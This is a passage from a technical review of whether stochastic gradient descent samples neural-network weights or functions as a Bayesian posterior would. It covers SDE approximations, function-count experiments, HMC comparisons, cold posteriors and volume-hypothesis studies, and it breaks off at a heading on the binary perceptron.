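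Loops could produce all of this, but so could more ordinary behaviour. The position of a weight in a valley of curvature a stays correlated over about 1/(ηa) steps, which is a long time at their learning rate of 0.001, and a slow drift downhill would add low frequencies. The experiment shows that the network was not jittering independently around a minimum, but it does not show whether the network was moving in loops. Their picture of SGD circling a saddle point comes from a two-dimensional example they built by hand. The noise in that example is equal in both directions, so the drift has a rotating component that the gradient of a loss function cannot have.

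Later theory still includes these probability currents. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the failure of detailed balance as a fundamental departure from equilibrium thermodynamics. It adds that most rigorous treatments still rely on the continuous-time approximation. An exception is recent work on diagonal linear networks, in which each input is multiplied by a product of two weights, as in the cross-shaped example f(x) = abx. For these networks, theorists have derived exact long-run distributions using SGD's actual noise, including in cases where SGD can't reach every state.

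### Are the steps small enough?

Chaudhari and Soatto's theory and the temperature argument both replace SGD's discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a continuous random motion. Li, Tai and E (2018) proved in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* that, over a fixed stretch of training, the distribution of outcomes under SGD approaches the distribution under the SDE as the learning rate goes to zero. Learning rates used in practice are not close to zero, and simulating the SDE directly takes too much computation to be practical because it requires the full gradient and the noise covariance at many tiny steps.

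*On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) gives a test that needs less computation. Its algorithm, SVAG, takes steps l times smaller than SGD's and makes each gradient noisier to compensate. It adds the gradients of two independent batches, using unequal weights that sum to one so that the average gradient stays the same. For l = 2 the weights are about 1.37 and −0.37, which doubles the variance of the noise because 1.37² + 0.37² is about 2. With l = 1 SVAG is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it provably converges to the SDE. If the results don't change with l, the SDE is a good model of SGD at that learning rate.

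They trained a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, SVAG's accuracy curves matched SGD's for l up to 32. With batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, which keeps η/B the same, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's. They had predicted this failure from a condition they prove for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Roughly, once training has levelled off, the squared length of the full gradient must be smaller than the total variance of the batch noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, so large enough batches violate the condition.

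Another experiment tested the assumption that SGD's noise is Gaussian. Gradient descent without noise reached 75.5% test accuracy. SGD reached 89.4%, and full-batch gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the covariance of the noise and little on its exact distribution.

So the small-step assumption is better supported than the others, at least at moderate batch sizes. But Li and colleagues compared accuracies over ordinary training runs, and their theorem, like the earlier one, covers a fixed length of time, so neither result covers the long-run distribution. The SDE that passes their test also uses SGD's real noise covariance, which changes with the weights, so its success doesn't support the Langevin equation with constant, equal noise. Li and colleagues also give an example in which the η/B scaling rule holds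 at every batch size although the SDE fails, which further weakens the scaling rule as evidence for a posterior.

### Flat directions, vanishing noise and time

The quadratic assumption fails in deep networks because they have degenerate parameters, where the curvature a is zero in some directions and the formula ηc/(2aB) breaks down. Singular learning theory is needed for the same reason. If the noise persists in those directions, SGD wanders because nothing pulls it back. If the noise follows the curvature, both are zero, and the behaviour depends on how fast each vanishes nearby. Larsson's analysis of Langevin motion along degenerate minima avoids the problem by assuming equal noise. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not. Others model SGD's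 slowing with a diffusion equation adapted to such obstacles.

The assumption of constant noise fails most clearly in networks that fit their training data perfectly. Suppose y = w*x holds exactly for every example. The gradient from each example is then x²(w − w*), so every batch has zero gradient at w*. A step on a single example multiplies the error w − w* by 1 − ηx², and with a small enough learning rate the error shrinks to zero. SGD's long-run variance is therefore zero, whereas the posterior's is still 1/(na).

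*Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) studies a continuous-time version of this problem and allows for such collapsed distributions. It also proves that heavy tails, meaning extreme values far more frequent than a Gaussian allows, emerge depending on the step size. A Gaussian posterior has no such tails at any temperature. The discrete case suggests why they emerge in SGD. When the fit is imperfect, each step multiplies the error by a random factor and adds random noise, so a run of large factors can move w far from the optimum.

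Even with ideal noise, Langevin motion needs enough time to reach its long-run distribution. The time to cross a barrier in the loss grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by T. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 10 and c = 1, T is 0.005, so a barrier of 0.1 multiplies the crossing time by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. Within a single valley, a direction with curvature 0.000001 takes about ten million steps to settle, while Li and colleagues' run with batches of 128 lasted about 117,000 steps.

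*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares two orders of taking the long-time and zero-noise limits. If training time goes to infinity first and the noise then goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the best solutions. If the noise goes to zero first, training can stay in whatever local minimum it reached. The first order describes the posterior, but training with weak noise for a limited time may be closer to the second.

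The sampling claim therefore fails for the weights of deep networks. Its best replacement is the SDE with SGD's real noise, which tracks training well at ordinary settings but has no known general formula for its long-run distribution. Formulas exist for special cases. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) gives them for networks whose output does not change when all the weights grow by the same factor, but it again assumes equal noise. The claim could still hold for functions, because SGD could have the wrong distribution over weights and still find each function with about the probability the posterior gives it.

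## Does SGD find each function as often as Bayesian sampling would?

SGD does not sample a deep network's weights from the Bayesian posterior, but it may still find each function as often as Bayesian sampling would, since networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

### Counting functions

Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis tested this by training the same network between ten thousand and a million times and counting how often each function appeared. They needed a coarse definition of "function" to see any function more than once, so they used two-class tasks and identified a function with the labels a network gives to a fixed test set, usually of 100 inputs. They counted only networks that classified every training example correctly, so the functions differ only in their test labels. With 100 test inputs, there are still 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions,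 or about 10³⁰.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. The share of runs that end at a function f estimates P_SGD(f | S), where S is the training set.

For a function that fits the training set, the Bayesian probability is

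P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior give exactly these labels on the training and test inputs, and P(S) is the probability that they fit the training set. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 labels would take far too long, so Mingard and his co-authors used an approximation. If a network is infinitely wide and its weights are independent and random, its outputs form a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines the covariances. With squared-error loss, one can condition this Gaussian on the training labels exactly. Each draw from the conditioned distribution gives 100 numbers, whose signs are the predicted labels.

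### How close the match is

SGD and the Gaussian process agreed closely on the digits. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Each function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the two, although the average probability of a candidate function is about 10⁻³⁰.

The agreement was weaker on some other tasks. The table gives results for squared-error loss, including two variants of SGD (Adam and Adadelta) that adapt the step size for each weight. The last two columns give the share of training runs, and of Bayesian draws, that produced functions found by both methods.

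| Task and optimiser | Test error, trained | Test error, Bayesian | Shared functions, training runs | Shared functions, Bayesian draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Digits with 20% random labels, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

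Low shares can come from small samples as well as from real differences between the two methods. The film-review experiment, for instance, used only 2,200 training runs, and many functions were too rare to appear in both samples.

The hundreds of matching functions in the digit result amount to fewer independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and his co-authors found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of the probabilities of its mistakes. If one image is misclassified in 20% of runs and another in 10%, both are misclassified in about 2%. A few hard images account for most of the errors, so if SGD and the Gaussian process misclassify each of these equally often, they will also agree on the probabilities of all the functions that combine those mistakes. The finding is still informative because SGD and the Gaussian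 process need not misclassify the same images most often.

### The effect of the optimiser's settings

The Bayesian probabilities don't depend on batch size, learning rate or choice of optimiser, but the training results do. With Adam and cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers), the average error on the digits was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the largest batch size reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. At a fixed batch size of 128, the error ranged from 1.02% with RMSprop to 2.63% with Adagrad, both also variants of SGD.

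Mingard and his co-authors call these differences second-order effects. They conclude that the network's bias before training, not SGD, explains why large networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser's settings matter for fine-tuning. This is reasonable if we compare trained networks with the 10³⁰ functions that fit the data, most of which get about half the test images wrong. But a twofold difference in error rate is large for anyone choosing between two trained networks, and the posterior can't predict it.

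### Why the match arises and when it breaks

Each run stopped as soon as the network fitted the training data, so SGD had no time to approach a long-run distribution. Linear models show how training can produce posterior samples anyway. Suppose the output is w₁ + w₂, the only training example has target 1, and both weights start as independent draws from the same Gaussian. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes their sum until it equals 1 but does not change their difference. The sum and difference are independent under the Gaussian prior, so conditioning on a sum of 1 does not change the distribution of the difference either. The trained weights therefore have exactly the posterior distribution, without any gradient noise. Matthews and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression in 2017.

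Very wide networks trained with tiny steps behave much like linear models. This approximation is called the neural tangent kernel, and Mingard and his co-authors sampled functions from it too. These functions accounted for only 65.8% of the real SGD runs on the digits, so the approximation explains only part of the match between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

Their own explanation compares the volume of weights that compute f, which determines f's Bayesian probability, with the volume of starting points from which training leads to f. If the first volume varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it, even if training distorts it considerably. If the first varies little, the distortions can determine which functions training finds most often.

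The experiment with random labels supports this explanation. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones made the Bayesian probabilities much less lopsided, and three-quarters of SGD runs ended on functions the Gaussian process did not find. SGD's test error was more than twice the Bayesian error. Reducing the training set to 1,000 correctly labelled digits also weakened the match, and only about 40% of Adagrad runs ended on functions the Gaussian process found. The agreement therefore seems to depend on the task, and is strongest where the posterior is heavily concentrated on a few functions.

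### Errors in the Bayesian estimate

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, had already made such a comparison on a smaller network. They too used the infinite-width method, which goes back to a proof by Radford Neal in the 1990s. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output, and it trained on 118 of the 128 possible input combinations. They averaged over training sets and compared how often training found each function with the estimate from a Gaussian process. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network gets wrong.

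The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, when the prior allowed large weights (a standard-deviation setting of 10). With a setting of 1, the correlation was significantly worse. Valle Pérez and colleagues called the results promising but said the question needed much more work. The choice of prior matters for any such test because SGD has no explicit prior, and adjusting the prior afterwards can improve the match.

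Cross-entropy loss causes another problem, because the Gaussian process posterior then can't be computed exactly. Both groups approximated it with a Gaussian, using a method called expectation propagation, whose absolute values can be far off. Mingard and his co-authors rescaled the estimates so that the probabilities of the functions found added up to one. The scaling factor was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar signals and 115,000 for the film reviews. Rescaling keeps the relative probabilities but makes agreement in absolute size partly automatic. Valle Pérez and colleagues thought the approximation overestimated probabilities, whereas the later work found that it underestimated them, especially for complex functions.

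In a further test on the network with seven inputs, Mingard and his co-authors used neither the infinite-width nor the Gaussian approximation. They sampled from the exact posterior by drawing the network's weights at random ten billion times and keeping the draws that fitted 32 of the 128 inputs. The frequencies with which SGD found the functions correlated with their exact probabilities and were similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as the posterior would.

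This is the cleanest evidence that SGD matches Bayesian sampling, but it covers only easy tasks. The targets had to be functions that random weights produce fairly often, because otherwise too few draws would have fitted the training data. Such targets suit the network's prior, and the volume argument predicts that SGD and Bayesian sampling will agree in that case.

### Sampling the posterior of a larger network

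For a larger network, one can sample the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface and accepts or rejects its end point. HMC uses the gradient on all the data, and its samples approach the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used 512 specialised chips and as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD through the data. Three chains produced 240 samples each.

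They compared the HMC samples' averaged predictions with those of other methods on the test photographs. "Agreement" in the table is the share of photographs for which a method's top choice matches HMC's. The distance is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 (identical predicted probabilities) to 1. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
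|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Average of 50 networks trained by SGD | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |

The row for the average of 50 SGD networks is a fairer test than the row for one network, because a single draw from the posterior would also differ from the posterior average. If SGD sampled functions from the posterior, this average should match HMC nearly as well as the HMC chains match each other. It comes fairly close, but its distance from HMC is about one and a half times the distance between HMC chains. It is also more confident in its predictions than HMC. But SGLD, which is designed to sample the posterior, does hardly better than the SGD networks.

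Part of the gap may come from the prior. Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the penalty on large weights they chose for SGD corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, whereas HMC used 1/5. How SGD produces variety among networks may also matter. According to *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022), ensembles that also use random changes during training, such as switching off units, approximate the posterior more accurately than plain ensembles in a number of settings.

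The predictions differed more on CIFAR-10 photographs that had been blurred or otherwise corrupted. The 50 SGD networks' agreement with HMC fell to 79.3%, compared with 86.0% between HMC chains. HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as a single SGD network's and well below the 77.0% reached by averaging the 50 SGD networks' predictions. Methods that make similar predictions on familiar inputs can therefore differ considerably on unfamiliar ones.

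HMC is also an imperfect reference. Izmailov and colleagues found that separate chains covered the same range for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but some individual weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. The chains were much more similar in the functions they sampled than in the weights. Comparing chains also cannot rule out that most of the posterior lies in a region none of them visited.

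### Cold posteriors

In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported that the ordinary posterior predicts worse than a single network trained by SGD. They found that predictions improved greatly when they sampled instead from a "cold" posterior, proportional to

(likelihood × prior)^(1/T), with T below 1

This differs slightly from the tempered posterior in the free energy formula, because the exponent also applies to the prior. At T = 0.1 the log-likelihood is multiplied by ten, and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its original variance. If the ordinary posterior did much worse than SGD, SGD could hardly be sampling from it.

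Izmailov and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original code and traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. They suggest that altered copies act like extra data, so a posterior that counts each image only once is too spread out, and lowering T compensates. In their own experiment on film reviews, which tested temperatures from 0.03 to 10, the ordinary posterior at T = 1 had the best accuracy and log-likelihood. Colder posteriors did help with corrupted images.

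Later work points to other causes. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) tested a range of methods on the same film-review task. The cold posterior effect was strong for methods that approximate the posterior with a Gaussian and very mild for samplers based on stochastic gradients, which suggests that crude approximations cause much of it. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a wrong likelihood or prior produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data poorly. The effect still appears in some settings. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned to play small video games by Bayesian Q-learning (estimating the future reward of each action) did better at lower temperatures, with 50 runs for each setting.

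The original finding is therefore weak evidence that SGD and the posterior differ, but the explanation makes the two harder to compare. Image classifiers usually train with augmentation, which makes it unclear what the likelihood should be, and so which posterior SGD ought to match. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* shows that a cold posterior is also an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. If SGD matched the posterior at some temperature, the match would still be Bayesian in that sense, but it would be less impressive if someone chose the temperature to produce it.

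### Function frequencies and the free energy

The function counts are relevant to the free energy. In Mingard et al.'s setting, parameters have likelihood one if they fit the training data and zero otherwise. If f fits the data, the region of parameters that compute f therefore has a posterior weight equal to its prior volume P(f), and its free energy is −log P(f). If SGD finds functions in proportion to their Bayesian probabilities, it also favours regions of low free energy as strongly as the Bayesian posterior does. A tenfold difference in probability corresponds to a free energy difference of 2.3. In Watanabe's formula, with 10,000 examples and everything else equal, a difference of only ¼ in λ would produce that free energy difference.

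However, the experiments do not separate the terms of that formula. All the functions they compare fit the training data perfectly, so the results cannot show whether SGD accepts a higher loss in exchange for a lower λ, as the posterior does. The volume of a region depends on constant factors as well as on λ, and the Gaussian process gives the total volume without reference to a finite network's weights. Nobody measured λ for the functions that SGD found most often.

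Function counts also don't show where SGD ends up among the weights that compute a given function. In the model f(x) = abx with a true slope of zero, every point on the a and b axes computes the same function. SGD could stop far from the origin on one axis in every run, or always stop at the origin, which is more degenerate, and the counts would be identical.

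## Are trained networks typical low-loss solutions or rare ones?

A typical solution is a network drawn at random, by volume, from all those that fit the training data. Sampling from a very cold posterior gives the same kind of network if the prior is uniform and the loss counts training errors. If SGD behaves like posterior sampling at low temperature, trained networks should therefore look typical. Checking whether they do requires no infinite-width approximation, so it can be done in cases that the function counts could not cover.

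### The volume hypothesis

Some networks fit the training data but fail on new data. In a toy example from *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) fitted 11 training points while adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on five test points. Ordinary training doesn't end at such solutions. One proposed explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more volume than those that don't, so almost any method of reaching low loss will find them.

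With many weights, small differences in a region's width produce enormous differences in its volume. A region twice as wide along each of 1,000 directions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times the volume.

Huang, Emam and colleagues had already argued in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) that the optimiser matters less to generalisation than the shape of the loss. They trained one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two methods that use no gradients. All 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model.

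Chiang and colleagues replaced training with a "guess and check" procedure, which draws every weight uniformly at random and repeats until a network gets every training example right. This samples exactly from the coldest posterior. They found that, with few training examples, guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, as did a search method that compares losses without computing gradients.

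Guessing is practical only for a few examples. If a random network's answers were coin flips, fitting 32 two-class examples would take about four billion guesses.

### Initialisation changes the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the agreement to SGD's poor initialization. Chiang and colleagues had drawn SGD's initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so by the time it classifies every training example correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradients nearly vanish. SGD then stops with the decision boundary close to the training points.

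Guess and check doesn't have this problem. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive constant rescales a ReLU network's output but leaves its classifications unchanged, so the scale of the random weights doesn't affect guessing.

Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by guess and check, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialisation, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and the guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights that engineers normally use, the SGD average rose to 96.3% and the guess-and-check average did not change. Running SGD from the guess-and-check networks improved nearly all of them, even though they already made no training errors.

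They then varied the size of the network, using up to 32 training examples and three architectures. Wider networks did better under SGD, but width made little difference to the results of guessing or to the share of random networks that fit the data. Deeper networks did worse under guessing, and worse or about the same under SGD. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm of depth from the architecture, at least with so little data.

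The disagreement about width also depended on how to compare networks that all have zero training errors. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the size of its weights before computing the loss, and found that wider random networks did better within a given range of that loss. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, which relates more closely to the distance between an example and the decision boundary. They found that wider random networks did worse within a given range of the resulting loss. Average test accuracy needs neither adjustment, and by that measure SGD's solutions in these experiments are rare.

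### When typical solutions beat SGD

Physicists have found a gap in the other direction. They call the logarithm of a region's volume its entropy, and can estimate it with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk that becomes less likely to return to places it has visited often. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used this algorithm on a small network that separated points on a spiral. Among networks with zero training error, the states with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

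*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to networks with up to a million parameters. According to the 2026 journal version, the states with the most volume at low training loss generally outperform those that SGD reaches, and the advantage is larger in narrower networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a later paper that tries to reconcile these experiments, reports that the advantage disappears in one of their examples when the network is wide enough.

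Zhang, Shang and colleagues, from the same group, applied the idea to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), they compare gradient training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as a glass. The optimiser settles into solutions that don't generalise, although solutions that generalise better have more volume.

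Yang and colleagues regard their result as support for the volume hypothesis, because generalising solutions dominate the volume. But the result is as hard to reconcile with the sampling claim as Peleg and Hein's is. If SGD drew typical solutions, it would perform neither better nor worse than they do.

### Proofs for width and depth

Matrix factorisation is a setting where one can prove things about random solutions. The task is to recover a matrix from some of its entries by fitting a product of several weight matrices to the known entries. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices in the product get wider, and better as the number of matrices grows. They describe the width result as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient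 descent.

A small example suggests why typical low-loss solutions generalize worse as width grows. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, its first row is 1, 2 and its second row starts with 3, so the missing entry must be 6. If we multiply two random weight matrices, each entry of the product is a sum with as many terms as the matrices are wide, and for large widths the four entries are nearly independent Gaussians. Keeping only the products whose first three entries are about 1, 2 and 3 therefore leaves the fourth centered near zero, not 6. Most of the remaining volume belongs to matrices that are not close to rank one. Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices of fixed width is close to rank one.

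This doesn't settle the matter for networks, because other proofs show random solutions generalising. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from those that fit n examples to a given precision. They assume that some smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the true function. The probability that the random network misses on a new input by more than the allowed precision is then at most of order

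wdWD / n

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights restricted to a discrete set of values.

This is because the small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways. The spare units must not affect the w units in each layer that implement the small network, which constrains roughly wW incoming weights per layer. The remaining weights mostly lead into spare units and can vary freely. With W = 1,000 and w = 10, 99% of a layer's million weights are free. A solution that uses every unit to memorise the examples has much less freedom, so solutions close to the small network make up most of the volume once n is large enough.

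The number of examples needed depends on W. With D = 10 and d = 3, the bound becomes informative at around 300,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is far fewer than the nine million weights in such a network, but far more than most experiments in this literature use. Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt a fraction ε of the labels, which makes the error of order Wε. For W = 1,000 and 1% corrupted labels, this exceeds one, so the bound is uninformative. Their theorem gives the volume hypothesis a solid basis for large samples, but does not show whether SGD does better or worse than a random draw.

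### Between 30 and 600 examples

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the experiments against the hypothesis used at most 32 examples, while those in favour used many more. To cover the gap, they measured typical solutions with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among ten classes.

Guessing weights is infeasible at that size, so they used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and estimated the number g(A, Q) of weight settings that give each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so the values of g(A, Q) add up to 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸, which has nearly 23,000 digits.

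The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates such numbers without listing the settings:

1. Start with the guess g = 1 everywhere and any setting of the weights.
2. Flip a few weights at random (three to nine, in most of their runs) and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair by a factor f, which starts at e.
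5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue until f is almost exactly one.

If a thousand times more settings give one pair than another, a plain random walk would visit the first pair about a thousand times more often. The rule in step 3 cancels this excess only when the estimates of g are right, so an even spread of visits is a sign that they are. Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-percentage-point window around the peak. Several walkers covered overlapping parts of the window and sometimes exchanged settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

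Among the settings with no training errors, g falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. The test accuracy there is therefore that of a typical solution. For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with the Adam optimiser, using the gradient on either all the data (GD) or small batches (SGD). They kept a continuous copy of each weight, updated the copy, and used its sign in the network. The table below gives the test accuracies for the base network, and its last column gives the typical solution's error rate divided by that of GD.

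| Data | Examples | Typical solution | GD | SGD | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 |
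| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes the main influence as data accumulate. On the digits, the gap between GD and the typical solution shrinks from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points with more data. Networks with an extra layer or twice the width gave similar results in most cases, although the gap for the deeper network on the digits grew again between 300 and 600 examples.

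The shrinking gap supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because all accuracies rise toward 100% with more data and gaps in percentage points tend to shrink anyway. On the digits, GD went from making 1.7 times fewer errors to making 2.2 times fewer, and the ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks. On the clothing images, the ratio fell for all three networks. Six hundred examples is 1% of either training set, and the table does not show that the gap would close.

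The table also shows that batch noise does not explain why trained networks do better than typical ones, since full-batch GD beat SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and sample size. Training reached unusually good solutions here without the noise that makes SGD resemble Langevin sampling.

The dependence on sample size does fit the function counts from the previous section, where SGD matched the Gaussian process less closely with 1,000 digits than with 10,000. Pakman and colleagues also found that test accuracy varies less among networks that fit the training data perfectly as the training set grows. When networks of similar accuracy occupy nearly all the volume, only a strongly biased training method would find one with a different accuracy.

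Their more basic objection to the volume hypothesis is that "good solutions have more volume" restates what needs explaining, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, which are not part of the training loss. They prefer to say that architectures give simple functions more volume, and that this helps when the true function is simple. The matrix example is the opposite case, since a wide product gives most of its volume to matrices with no structure, so random solutions generalise badly.

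### The volume around one trained network

Another approach measures the region around a trained network directly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define this region as the weights that can be reached in a straight line from the trained ones while the network's predictions stay within a small KL divergence of the original's. They then estimate the probability that random initialisation would land there.

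For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is almost 12 decimal digits, or 39 bits, per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. Either training has moved many weights far into the tails of the initial distribution, or the estimate is much too low.

This method may well underestimate the volume. It picks random directions, finds the distance r in each at which the predictions change too much, and averages rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. One direction in a million with a large r can dominate this average, and a sample of a hundred directions will usually miss it. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by choosing flatter directions more often, using the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps. They acknowledge that they don't know how far their estimate is from the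 true volume.

The comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" copy whose loss also rewarded mistakes on a set of held-out images. By the end of training, the poisoned copy generalised worse and had a smaller neighbourhood than the original. Before about 30,000 steps its neighbourhood was larger, probably because the conflicting objective had slowed its learning. The neighbourhoods of both the classifier and the language model shrank during training.

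As the tolerance (the allowed change in predictions) shrinks, their volumes fall with exponent n/2, as in a regular model, but estimates of the learning coefficient λ in networks are far lower than n/2. They suggest that the KL divergence or the Gaussian prior is responsible. The method itself may also contribute. Almost any fixed random direction changes some weights that affect the predictions, so the divergence grows quadratically and r shrinks as the square root of the tolerance. Then rⁿ shrinks with exponent n/2 however degenerate the minimum is, unless the sample includes the rare flat directions. Volumes measured in this way can rank solutions but probably can't test predictions about λ.

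Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample from the posterior. They defend a weaker claim, that the optimiser distributes its end points between basins according to their volume, though the distribution within each basin may differ from the posterior. A quadratic valley with unequal noise, which Mandt and colleagues analysed, is consistent with the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

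### Sharp solutions that generalise better

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used the same kind of estimate to ask why small datasets don't yield better networks. A network trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution to the 60-example problem too. It reaches 97.7% test accuracy, while a network trained on only 60 examples reaches 67.5%.

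Its basin was much smaller than the other when they measured both with the loss on the 60 examples. The same held for classifying photographs, where training at every sample size found solutions with larger basins than those found with more data. Adding data shrank nearly all the basins. Those of poorly generalising solutions shrank fastest, or vanished because the solutions no longer fitted the data.

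This counts against the idea that flat minima generalise best. The Bayesian theory would lead us to expect it, because the posterior increasingly favours accuracy over volume as n grows. The agreement is only qualitative, because Fan and colleagues didn't estimate λ and their volumes are defined by a fixed loss threshold of 0.1.

Two exceptions were a two-dimensional spiral dataset and modular arithmetic, where training on large enough samples found solutions with smaller basins than some alternatives. In the arithmetic task, the basin shrank steadily through 5,000 passes over the data while test accuracy rose. Fan and colleagues point out that solutions of one kind can each have a small basin and still together hold most of the volume if there are enough of them. This explanation is only a possibility, because the variation between random seeds was about as large as the differences they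 were measuring.

It would also reconcile two findings about grokking that seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that generalising solutions have more volume in total, and Fan and colleagues found that each one has less. Older work in statistical physics focuses on this distinction between the size of a region and the number of such regions.

### The binary perceptron

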